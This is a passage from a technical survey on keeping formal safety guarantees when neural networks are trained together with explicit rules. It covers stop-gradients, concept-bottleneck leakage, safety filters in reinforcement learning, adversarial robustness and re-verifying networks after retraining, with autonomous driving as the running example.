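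| Both parts trained | The network and $\phi$ | All of this, and that $\phi$ is in the proved range | Bird recognition: 19.9 per cent errors, against 24.0 for parts trained separately |

Joint training can teach the network what the explicit part needs. A network trained alone to estimate distance may get the same penalty for a 3 m error at 200 m as at 35 m. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, the error at 35 m can cause a collision, while the one at 200 m has no effect on braking. Joint training with a loss on the final command concentrates corrections on the errors that affect braking. It can also replace hand-tuned settings at the interface, such as the probability threshold for registering a pedestrian.

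The argument for static integration is that it doesn't change parts that have already been checked. Engineers can compare each part's output with its own specification, replace one part without retraining the others, and keep using old test results. After joint training, the estimate passed to the braking rule may no longer be a distance in metres, so engineers may have nothing to compare it with.

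Freezing the network does not help if the inputs in use violate the proof's assumptions. Suppose the engineers measured an error of up to 2 m in daylight and built in a 2 m margin, but at night the frozen network overestimates the gap by 5 m. The rule commands braking when the estimate is 37 m, but the true gap is 32 m, so the car hits the obstacle at 6.9 m/s even though no component has changed since the engineers checked it. More training on images taken at night could make the car safer.

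### Stop-gradients

Engineers can train some parts of a connected system and protect others with a stop-gradient. This operation, written $\mathrm{sg}$, passes a value forward unchanged but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass:

$$\mathrm{sg}(z) = z, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(z)}{\partial z} = 0$$

If the explicit part computes $y = g(\mathrm{sg}(z);\phi)$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, the gradient of a loss on $y$ reaches $\phi$ but not the network that produced $z$. A stop-gradient on the distance estimate would therefore have prevented the braking loss from training the network to add 2 m. To keep $\phi$ fixed instead, engineers exclude it from the trained parameters, but the gradient can still pass through the rule and train the network.

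The protection has to cover the whole path from the image to the interface. If the distance network shares its early layers with a network that recognises road signs, training on road signs can change the distance estimates. Some layers also keep running averages of their inputs, and these averages can change during training without any gradient update.

Protecting one part can also cause training to change another instead. Suppose the distance network is protected but the 2 m safety margin is trainable. Minimising the loss from imitating human drivers then shrinks the margin towards zero, which brings back the same danger. If the engineers keep the margin at 2 m too, the loss stays higher and the car keeps braking early.

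*Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, 2026) tested this kind of protection in small simulated worlds. A pretrained vision network fed a layer that assigned each observation one of 64 symbols, and a scripted teacher supplied object names, 70 per cent of them correct. When gradients from the naming task could change the symbol layer, the standard version ended up using about 2 of the 64 symbols. Four modified versions kept between 4 and 17 in use but named at most 9.2 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 2.8 per cent for guessing. When the symbol layer was frozen, all 64 symbols stayed in use and accuracy was about 50 per cent.

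The results suggest that training on a loss can destroy distinctions that do not help reduce it, but the evidence is limited to five runs per version in toy environments. Nobody had proved anything about the frozen layer, a random projection, so the study did not test whether a guarantee survives. In later experiments on a simulated desktop, the frozen layer used only about 18 of its 64 symbols on average. Six versions of one training method are not enough to establish Fang's conclusion that tuning cannot solve the problem. Feedback from the naming task raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points across three runs when it changed the features ahead of the protected layer.

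### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and then predicts a label from them, such as the species of a bird. These models usually come without a formal guarantee, but they allow a direct comparison of training methods because people have labelled the quantities at the interface. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared three methods:

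- Independent training fits the concept network to the concept labels and the label predictor to the true concepts, then connects them.
- Sequential training fits the concept network first, then fits the label predictor to its outputs.
- Joint training adjusts both together, with a loss that adds the label error to $\lambda$ times the concept error.

The bird task had 11,788 photographs, 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes. The medical task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts.

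| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Typical error in x-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| No concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

Joint training clearly improved bird identification, but on the x-rays it did no better than sequential training. The gain on birds also disappeared in another test, where each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind afterwards. Independent and joint models both misidentified 48.2 per cent of the birds in that test.

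A person can correct a wrong concept while the model is in use, and the model then updates its label. Such corrections worked best with independent training, where the label predictor was trained on true concepts. But *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a predictor was never trained on the noisy concepts it receives in use. In one jointly trained x-ray model with a low $\lambda$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate.

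### Leakage through the concepts

Replacing predicted concepts with correct ones can make the final prediction worse when the label predictor relies on extra information in the predicted values. For example, suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and a network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 when there is a pedestrian, 0.2 when there is only a red light, and 0.1 when there is neither. With a threshold of 0.5, the network is right about pedestrians every time. But a learned label predictor can use the difference between 0.1 and 0.2 to detect a red light. If somebody corrects the 0.2 to 0, the label predictor loses that information and the car may drive through the red light.

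Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this effect with a concepts-task leakage score:

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c;\, y) - I(c;\, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$c$ is the true concept, $\hat c$ the predicted one and $y$ the label. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I$ is how much of it knowing the concept removes. If pedestrians and red lights each appear independently in half the images, the uncertainty about whether to stop is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a pedestrian removes 0.31 bits, but the network's output removes all 0.81. The score is (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62. A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about each other.

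In their experiments, independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts had leakage scores close to zero on every dataset. Joint models leaked less as $\lambda$ increased, but their leakage never reached zero. Two joint models for pictures of simple shapes differed only in $\lambda$, and both identified every concept and label correctly, so ordinary test scores did not distinguish them. When the team replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed at 100 per cent accuracy and the other fell to about 33 per cent.

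Leakage was usually worse when the labelled concepts were not sufficient for the task, or when the label predictor was too simple. In both cases the network can lower the loss by encoding extra information in the concept values. The type of value passed to the label predictor also matters. The joint bird model passed unbounded scores and had an error rate of 19.9 per cent. A version that passed probabilities had an error rate of 22.4 per cent, but correcting its concepts worked better. *Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the extra errors to harder optimisation. Reduced leakage could also explain some of them, since Parisini and colleagues found more leakage with unbounded scores than with probabilities.

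A stop-gradient does not remove leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones, although sequential training sends no gradient from the label to the concept network. A probability of "pedestrian" can depend on other things in the image even if the network learned only from pedestrian labels, and the label predictor can learn to use that dependence. Rounding each concept to yes or no removes most of the leaked information, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) states that weaker leakage can remain. A fixed rule that reads only the rounded value cannot use the probability's extra digits, though joint training can still give the symbol the wrong meaning, as in a reasoning shortcut.

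A low leakage score also does not show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures, with one training run each. A standard concept bottleneck model had a concepts-task leakage score of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts carry no hidden information because the label does not depend on them. The leakage score does not detect that this model bypasses the concepts a formal guarantee would rely on.

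*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real datasets rarely label every concept that matters. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independently trained model was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3 per cent, with almost the same concept quality. Its loss included the label error measured with all concepts replaced by the true ones, which taught the label predictor to respond to corrections. For each species, about 4.3 of this model's five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the independent model's top five, compared with about 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts.

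This is a good argument for tasks where accuracy matters most and people supply corrections. But it is still impossible to prove that the output depends only on the 22 named concepts, because the 500 extra values also affect it. A safety rule would have to be applied after the label predictor so that those values cannot bypass it.

Accuracy can improve without joint training. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) orders the concepts by usefulness and trains label predictors on nested sets of them. When the concept network was trained first and received no gradient from the labels, accuracy on the bird dataset was 72.1 per cent with 16 concepts and 73.8 per cent with 112, compared with 70.4 per cent for the standard independent model and 69.9 per cent for the sequential one. The paper calls this a zero-leakage protocol, but by Parisini and colleagues' account, blocking the gradient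 is not enough to rule out leakage.

### Safety filters during training and at deployment

In reinforcement learning, engineers can keep a safety filter active while the controller learns, or train the controller without it and add it at deployment. A valid filter keeps the deployed system safe either way, because it can override any action the controller chooses. The timing affects the number of accidents during training and how well the controller works with the filter.

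*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with an ideal safety filter need not reduce final performance. The ideal filter allows any action after which the system can still stay safe forever, and replaces any other action with one that meets this condition. Every controller is therefore safe when its actions pass through the filter. The filter never changes the actions of a controller that is already safe, so the best performance possible with the filter equals the best possible among safe controllers. A learning algorithm that finds the best controller in the filtered environment therefore matches the best safe controller, as long as the same filter stays in place at deployment. A filter that also blocks some safe actions still keeps the system safe but may rule out the best behaviour.

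One experiment used a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything, with five runs per method. One filter simulated a safe stop before it allowed each action, and the car had no violations during training. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of the two methods trained without a filter. Both filtered controllers earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. The experiment did not include a controller trained without a filter and then deployed with one.

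HardNet's steering test included that case, and adding the layer late roughly tripled the cost. Oh and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which controllers that did not account for a filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated overrides made the system oscillate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. If engineers replace the filter with a different valid one, the system remains safe but may perform worse.

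Training with a filter can make the controller depend on it. Suppose the filter limits the speed at which a robot approaches an obstacle to 10 m/s. Proposals of 10 and 30 m/s both result in 10 m/s and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safer one. A controller that performs perfectly with the filter can therefore drive into the obstacle when the filter is removed. This may partly explain why the robot in *CBF-RL* did much worse without its filter.

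A policy trained with a safety filter does not always come to depend on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a simulated drifting car learned faster and earned more reward with a filter than without one. The filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later, although the paper illustrates this with only three episodes.

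*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more deliberate remedy, which adds the size of the filter's correction to the training loss. In the example, the proposal of 30 m/s would be penalised for a 20 m/s correction, and the proposal of 10 m/s would not be penalised. With an ideal filter, this penalty does not change the best achievable behaviour, because the best safe controller never needs correcting. The penalty encourages the controller to propose safe actions itself but does not guarantee that it will.

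The guarantee is weaker when the filter learns too. *FAITH* (2026) alternates between training a controller and a filter, holding the filter fixed during each controller update. The paper proves a lemma about an ideal filter, but the learned filter only approximates that ideal, even while it is held fixed. The paper therefore states that the lemma is not a guarantee for the deployed controller.

### Robustness under attack

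A fixed explicit part also does not make a jointly trained system robust to small, deliberate changes in its inputs. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested systems built with Scallop, a logic programming language that lets gradients pass through its rules. For each task, they trained a network through a fixed logic program and compared it with a fully neural system that used the same type of network for perception. They searched for small changes to the images or sound that would cause mistakes. The table gives the results for the Scallop setting in which the program considers the three most probable proofs of each answer.

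| Task | Accuracy, neural | Accuracy, hybrid | Share of accuracy lost under attack, neural | Share lost, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add five handwritten digits | 0.283 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.104 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.314 | 0.090 |
| Recognise everyday objects | 0.772 | 0.713 | 0.972 | 0.943 |
| Identify leaves | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.705 |
| Decide whether a path connects two dots | 0.726 | 0.734 | 0.713 | 0.990 |
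| Recognise spoken words | 0.862 | 0.848 | 0.664 | 0.869 |

The difference was most striking on adding five digits, but it is hard to interpret because the neural system had barely learned that task. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test, since both systems were almost always right before the attack. Under attack, the hybrid lost 9 per cent of its accuracy and the neural system lost 31 per cent. Giving a system the correct arithmetic can therefore make it more robust, but the hybrids were less robust than the neural systems on the leaf, path and speech tasks.

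The path task shows how a correct program can receive fragile input. The network was supposed to give the program the positions of dots and the connections between them. When Richards and colleagues plotted what the program received, they found that the network was switching a single dot on and off in the same region of every image, wherever the real dots were. This reasoning shortcut matched the accuracy of the neural system, but an attacker could defeat it almost every time. The researchers could see the fault because the interface was readable.

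The experiment compared hybrid systems with neural ones. It did not include a hybrid whose network was trained separately and then connected to the same program, so it does not show whether joint training itself made the hybrids more or less robust.

### Training the parts in turn

The neural and explicit parts can also adapt to each other without gradients passing through the explicit part. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, NeSyS, which predicts what will happen next in text-based environments. A large language model examines a smaller model's mistakes and writes Python rules to correct them. NeSyS keeps a rule only if it improves accuracy on separate development data. The smaller model then trains mainly on examples that few rules cover, after which NeSyS discards rules that have become harmful and adds new ones.

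On a set of simulated science tasks, a small model with rules but no task training was right 48.8 per cent of the time. After both the model and the rules had adapted, with the model trained on 45 per cent of the training data, accuracy was 68.3 per cent. Ordinary training on all the data gave 64.4 per cent, but this baseline had no rules, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of adapting the two parts in turn from the benefit of having rules at all.

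NeSyS has no hard guarantee, even though it avoids passing gradients through the rules. A rule multiplies the probability of a prediction by an exponential factor, which can be very small but never zero, so a prediction the rule penalizes can still rank highest if the network gives it a high enough probability. The rules also change between rounds, so a proof about one version would not automatically apply to the next.

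## Proving the property again after training

Some guarantees depend on what the network has learned. The car in the crosswind stays on the road only if its controller's output stays within 1.25 of a target, and an ordinary network can learn weights that break this limit. Unless a design guarantees the property for all weights, engineers have to prove it for the weights they are about to deploy, and again after every update.

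### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A neural network verifier takes a set of inputs and tries to prove that the output has a given property for every input in the set. The set is usually infinite, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead of single inputs.

Suppose a small network reduces a car's braking by $y$ m/s², and the braking rule has a margin for reductions of up to 1.5. The network has one input $x$, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

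$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges puts $y$ between 0 and 2. The property $y \le 1.5$ is true, because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$ and never exceeds 1, but the computed range is too wide to prove it. The range is too wide because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which no input can cause.

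The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y \le 1$. If $x < 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and again $y \le 1$. These cases cover every input, so the property holds. The verifier can avoid the split by using tighter bounds. Over the whole range, $h_1 \le (1+x)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. Adding these inequalities cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$.

Both methods are sound, meaning the true range always lies inside the computed one. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has settled every case is also complete, so it ends with either a proof or a counterexample. But with $n$ neurons it may have to check $2^n$ cases. Verifiers that rely on rough bounds are much faster but are sometimes inconclusive.

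According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network that anyone had verified entirely in a general theorem prover had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had handled up to millions. Verification also requires engineers to describe the input set in numbers. They can do this for a controller that reads positions and speeds, but nobody can write down the set of all camera images that show an obstacle 35 m away. For image networks, they therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness, which means that the network's answer for one image stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

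### The embedding gap

A proof about a network becomes useful for a fused system when engineers connect it to a proof about the explicit part. Daggitt and colleagues write their three lemmas as

$$\forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \Xi(f)$$

Here $s$ is the explicit program and $\Psi$ is the safety property of the whole system. $\Phi$ is the requirement on the network $f$, expressed in ordinary units such as metres, and $\Xi$ is the same requirement in the scaled numbers that $f$ uses. The functions $e$ and $u$ convert to and from those numbers, respectively.

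A theorem prover such as Agda can prove the lemma about the explicit program, and a specialised verifier such as Marabou can prove the one about the network. Neither suits the middle lemma, which links the other two. Verifiers cannot analyse arbitrary conversion code, and in a theorem prover somebody would have to write out a requirement that might involve tens of thousands of scaled inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this lack of a practical method the "embedding gap".

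In their crosswind example, the conversion maps positions from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, so the current reading $p$ becomes $x_0 = (p+4)/8$ and the previous reading $q$ becomes $x_1 = (q+4)/8$. Substituting these into $|c + 2p - q| < 1.25$, where $c$ is the controller's output, gives

$$2.75 < 16x_0 - 8x_1 + c < 5.25$$

for $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Their tool, Vehicle, derives these numbers automatically and sends Marabou two queries. One looks for inputs that make the expression 2.75 or less, and the other for inputs that make it 5.25 or more. If neither search finds anything, the network meets the requirement, and Vehicle passes this result to Agda to complete the proof that the car stays on the road.

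The scaled numbers mean nothing to a reader, so mistakes are hard to spot. Suppose the engineers retrain the network with positions from −5 to 5 mapped onto the same range but reuse the old queries. If both readings are 3, the car needs an output between −4.25 and −1.75, but the old queries would accept −1.2. Marabou would answer the old queries correctly, but the car could still leave the road.

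Vehicle avoids this by generating the queries, the Agda statement and a training loss from one specification. If the conversion stays the same, engineers only need to rerun the two queries after retraining. If joint training also changes the conversion, they have to generate new queries first.

### A highway car over unlimited time

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove that a car never hits another car in its lane, however long the trip. They model the motion of the two cars with differential equations and check the proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof assumes that:

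- both cars drive straight ahead on one lane, never reverse and never exceed a speed limit;
- the controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds;
- the controlled car can always brake at $b$ or more, and the other car never brakes harder than $B$;
- the trip starts with enough distance for the controlled car to avoid a crash.

The other car can otherwise brake and accelerate freely. The limits can take any values, and the reaction time and braking may vary within them during the trip. The model gives the controller exact positions and speeds, so it leaves out errors in a camera's distance estimates.

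When the controlled car is behind, it may hold its speed only if it could still stop safely after another $T$ seconds:

$$x_e + Tv_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2b} + L < x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B}$$

Here $x_e$ and $v_e$ are the controlled car's position and speed, $x_o$ and $v_o$ are those of the car in front, and $L$ is a car's length. If both drive at 20 m/s, with $T = 0.5$ s, $b = 8$ m/s², $B = 10$ m/s² and $L = 5$ m, the controlled car must brake unless their positions are more than 20 m apart. Every permitted decision leaves it able to brake safely at the next decision, so the proof extends by induction to trips of any length.

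The theorem covers a neural controller if a safety filter, called a monitor, substitutes braking for any command that violates the condition. Without a monitor, a verifier must prove that the network's own commands satisfy the condition in every state the theorem covers. Retraining the network therefore requires a new proof unless a fixed monitor filters its commands.

Both networks that Prebet and colleagues trained failed this verification. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs that led to unsafe commands. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in normal traffic, and braking would have avoided all of them. The network alone crashed in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 trips where the car in front made an emergency stop. With a monitor it never crashed, although this test version of the monitor lacked verified arithmetic.

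Prebet and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to the training simulator, where the car in front rarely brakes hard. They therefore trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where emergency stops were common. It drove 1,000 test trips behind braking cars without a crash, but the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind braking cars. Of these, 181 and 40 respectively happened even when the controlled car braked, because the simulator calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse. The network caused almost all the other crashes, which random testing had missed.

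They also found a mismatch between the simulator's commands and the proof, which assumes that braking slows the car down. The simulator's "brake" command originally lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to it by speeding up to 15 m/s. They changed the simulator's commands before training their own networks.

### Verifying a network together with probabilistic rules

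*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) bounds the output of a whole fused system at once. The method applies to systems like DeepProbLog, which calculate the probability of a conclusion from the network's outputs. It compiles the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, then attaches the circuit to the network as extra layers. An ordinary network verifier can then take a range of pixel values for the image and calculate a range for the conclusion's probability.

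Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and small changes to an image keep the pedestrian probability $p$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and the red-light probability $r$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of stopping is $1 - (1-p)(1-r)$, which lies between 0.6 and 0.82. If the circuit instead calculates the same probability as $p + (1-p)r$, the verifier computes a wider range, 0.56 to 0.9, because it treats the two appearances of $p$ as unrelated. An exact method finds the true range, but with $n$ probabilities it may have to try all $2^n$ combinations of their end points.

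On sums of handwritten digits, the fast method's looseness only slightly reduced the share of cases it proved robust. With five digits and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it proved 76.7 per cent of test cases robust, compared with 78.3 per cent when a solver handled the rules exactly. With five digits and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the solver finished no cases in 72 hours. Marabou could not run on the complete system, and took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify just the small network that recognises single digits.

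They also applied the method to 3,143 frames selected from the ROAD-R driving videos. They trained two networks on four fifths of the frames and ran the verification on the rest, about 630. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and the other chose between braking and accelerating. The rules required braking for a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions at any time. A frame counted as robust if the probability that the outputs satisfied the rules stayed above one half for every permitted change to the image.

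| Largest change per pixel, $\varepsilon$ | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds, so engineers could repeat the whole test in about a minute after every update. But the changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the largest is a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Fog or a dirty lens changes an image far more. The 0 per cent may only mean that the bounds are too loose to show whether the networks fail at that level. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would allow much larger changes.

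The property can also hold when the most probable outputs break the rules. Suppose the networks assign probabilities of 0.6 to a red light, 0 to a car in front and 0.45 to braking. Manginas and colleagues' formula gives a probability of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67 that the outputs satisfy the rules, which passes the test. A car that acts on the more probable value of each output would still accelerate at a light it had classified as red.

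### Keeping a proof through retraining

A small change to the weights during retraining can break a verified property. If retraining changes the first neuron in the two-neuron network to $\max(0, 1.6x)$, the output reaches 1.6 at $x = 1$, which exceeds the margin of 1.5. Even if the property still holds, the old proof no longer applies because it was for different weights.

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) describes a way to retrain a network while preserving its verified properties. Before retraining, a verifier records a certificate, which gives a range for every neuron. The ranges in each layer imply those in the next, and the ranges in the last layer imply the property. Checking a certificate one layer at a time is much quicker than finding a new proof.

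During retraining, the method adds up to ten examples per certificate, drawn from the certified inputs and labelled by the old network. It also penalises neuron values that leave their certified ranges. Neither measure guarantees that the certificates will still hold, so the program checks them after each pass through the data. If one has failed, a verifier tries to prove the property again. If that fails too, the program adjusts the neurons' biases, the constants that they add to their weighted inputs.

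Suppose a neuron computes $wx + b$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and its certified range is −1.2 to 1.2. After training, $w = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, so its values run from −0.5 to 1.5. Any bias between −0.2 and 0.2 would keep the values within the certified range, and the program chooses the midpoint, 0. If training has raised $w$ to 1.3, no bias works, because the values span 2.6 and the certified range spans only 2.4. The program then tries to widen the certified range without losing the property.

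Pham and Sun tested the method on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and census records. The properties required that an aircraft network never give a certain piece of advice in certain situations, that the answers for 25 digits and 25 photographs be robust, and that ten predictions about people not depend on gender. The method preserved all 102 properties.

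| Task | Verified properties | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept with certificates | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The added examples alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. Only one network needed its biases repaired, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent. The method added little training time, at most about half a minute on the photographs. It does not guarantee that every property will survive, but Pham and Sun prove that any certificate left at the end is valid.

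Keeping the certificates also did not stop the networks from forgetting. In another test, a network learned the ten digits two at a time, over four rounds of retraining. It kept all 25 certificates, which covered images of 0 and 1, but its overall accuracy fell to 34.2 per cent and it recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7. Retaining a fifth of the old training data raised accuracy to 89.5 per cent, and again every certificate held. On the photographs, keeping the certificates lowered accuracy more clearly. With a fifth of the old data, accuracy after a single retraining was 39.8 per cent with the method and 46.8 per cent without it.

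### Reusing parts of the old proof

Incremental verification uses the old proof, which is no longer valid after retraining, to find a new one faster. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that stores the cases into which the verifier split the original problem. In the two-neuron example, the verifier first calculated a range that was too wide, then calculated one for each sign of $x$. If retraining changes the neurons to $\max(0, 1.2x)$ and $\max(0, -0.9x)$, the verifier can start with those two cases. It finds maximum outputs of 1.2 and 0.9, which proves the property in two calculations instead of three.

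The new proof is as reliable as one from scratch, because the verifier recalculates every bound with the new weights. The tool, IVAN, also drops splits that helped little in the original proof. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as ordinary verification for image networks and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft networks. The new network must have the same architecture as the original. The method works best when the weights have changed only slightly, for example through rounding, and joint training may change them more than that.

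A network may also lose the property during joint training, and engineers then want to find a counterexample quickly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* that their tool, Olive, matches IVAN when the property holds and does clearly better when a counterexample exists.

Another option is to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops this approach for networks that engineers shrink and retrain after validating them. If the old network never reduced braking by more than 1 m/s², and the new network's reduction differs from the old one's by at most 0.3 m/s², then the new reduction cannot exceed 1.3 m/s², which is within the margin of 1.5 m/s².

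Proof sharing saves work when a verifier checks many similar cases on one network. After proving one case, the verifier stores a template, which is a set of ranges for the neurons in a middle layer that always leads to the right answer. If the ranges for a later case fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that this often fails to save time. Using templates at fixed layers made verification up to 1.9 times as fast for some networks but up to 14 per cent slower for others. For a photograph network trained in the ordinary way, no question fitted the template. They attribute this to unstable neurons, whose input range includes both negative and positive values, like both neurons in the example before the split. A template that covers many questions has to allow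 for every neuron that is unstable in any of them, which can make its ranges too wide to prove anything. Their tool tries 200 sample questions first and uses templates only where they are likely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as using templates at fixed layers.

The weights stayed the same throughout these experiments, so the results do not measure savings after retraining. A template depends only on the layers that follow it, so it would remain valid if training changed only earlier layers, but joint training normally changes every layer. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) likewise reuses results for a fixed network while the property or the input set varies. This kind of reuse suits a system with a frozen network and a trainable explicit part, because changing an explicit parameter such as the braking rate can change what the proof requires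 of the network.

### Training towards a provable network

Engineers can also use the verifier's calculations as a training signal. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, calculate the factor $r$ by which the input set would have to shrink or grow for the outputs to just touch an unsafe region. Suppose the two-neuron network outputs $2|x|$ and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The inputs from −1 to 1 would have to shrink by a factor of $r = 0.75$, so the loss $1 - r$ is 0.25. Once training reduces the output to $1.4|x|$, $r$ is 1.07, the loss is negative and the whole input set is safe.

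Calculating $r$ exactly involves yes-or-no choices about each neuron, which give poor gradients. Chung and Kousik therefore train with a smooth approximation and run an exact check every five steps. Training stops only when the exact check succeeds, so the approximation does not weaken the proof. With 240 neurons, training took 48 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing gradients, at about 12 seconds per step. The exact check took a third of a second. An earlier method timed out with 30 neurons.

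They also applied the method to networks that control motion. For a simple system with known linear equations, they trained a three-neuron controller to keep the state inside a safe region, then used the exact check to prove that the state never leaves it. A second controller had to park a drifting car without hitting obstacles. Another network predicted the car's motion, and they allowed for prediction errors up to the largest found in a set of samples. The exact check covers both networks, but the guarantee holds for the car itself only if the prediction error never exceeds that sampled maximum.

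| Method | What the proof covers | What engineers must do after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The whole system, including a model of its surroundings | Rerun the network queries |
| KeYmaera X with a monitor | The whole system | Nothing, if the monitor stays fixed |
| KeYmaera X without a monitor | The whole system | Verify the network in every state the theorem covers |
| Probabilistic verification | Network and rules, close to given images | Recalculate all bounds |
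| Certified Continual Learning | The network only | Check the certificates, which the method does during training |
| IVAN and Olive | The network only | Prove the property again, starting from the old cases |
| Proof sharing | The network only, with fixed weights | Build new templates if later layers have changed |
| Reachability training | The network, or the network with a model of the motion | Repeat the exact check |

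A method that verifies only the network can prove the lemma about the network in a fused system's proof, but this is enough only if the rest of the proof still relies on the same lemma. Suppose joint training shrinks the braking rule's margin from 1.5 to 1 m/s², while certificates guarantee only that the network reduces braking by less than 1.5 m/s². The certificates are still valid, but the car can now brake less hard than its safety proof requires. The engineers have to work out the new limit on the network's reduction from the changed rule before they verify the network again.

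## Autonomous driving

A self-driving car combines most of the arrangements described so far. Neural networks interpret its sensor data and often plan its path, while rules, equations and filters limit what it may do. Guarantees proved for these explicit parts hold on the road only if the limits apply to the final command, the networks supply correct inputs, and the assumptions about brakes, road surfaces and other drivers are true.

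### Where the explicit parts sit

Self-driving cars traditionally use a modular stack, and *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial example. A perception module finds obstacles, traffic lights and the car's own position, and a prediction module forecasts how other road users will move. A planning module then computes a path, and a control module turns it into steering and braking. Engineers can train each network on its own task and write the planner as explicit code. A proof about the planner then remains valid after they retrain the perception network, as long as any error bound it relies on still holds. Zheng and colleagues judge that current verifiers cannot give comprehensive guarantees for a whole stack of this size.

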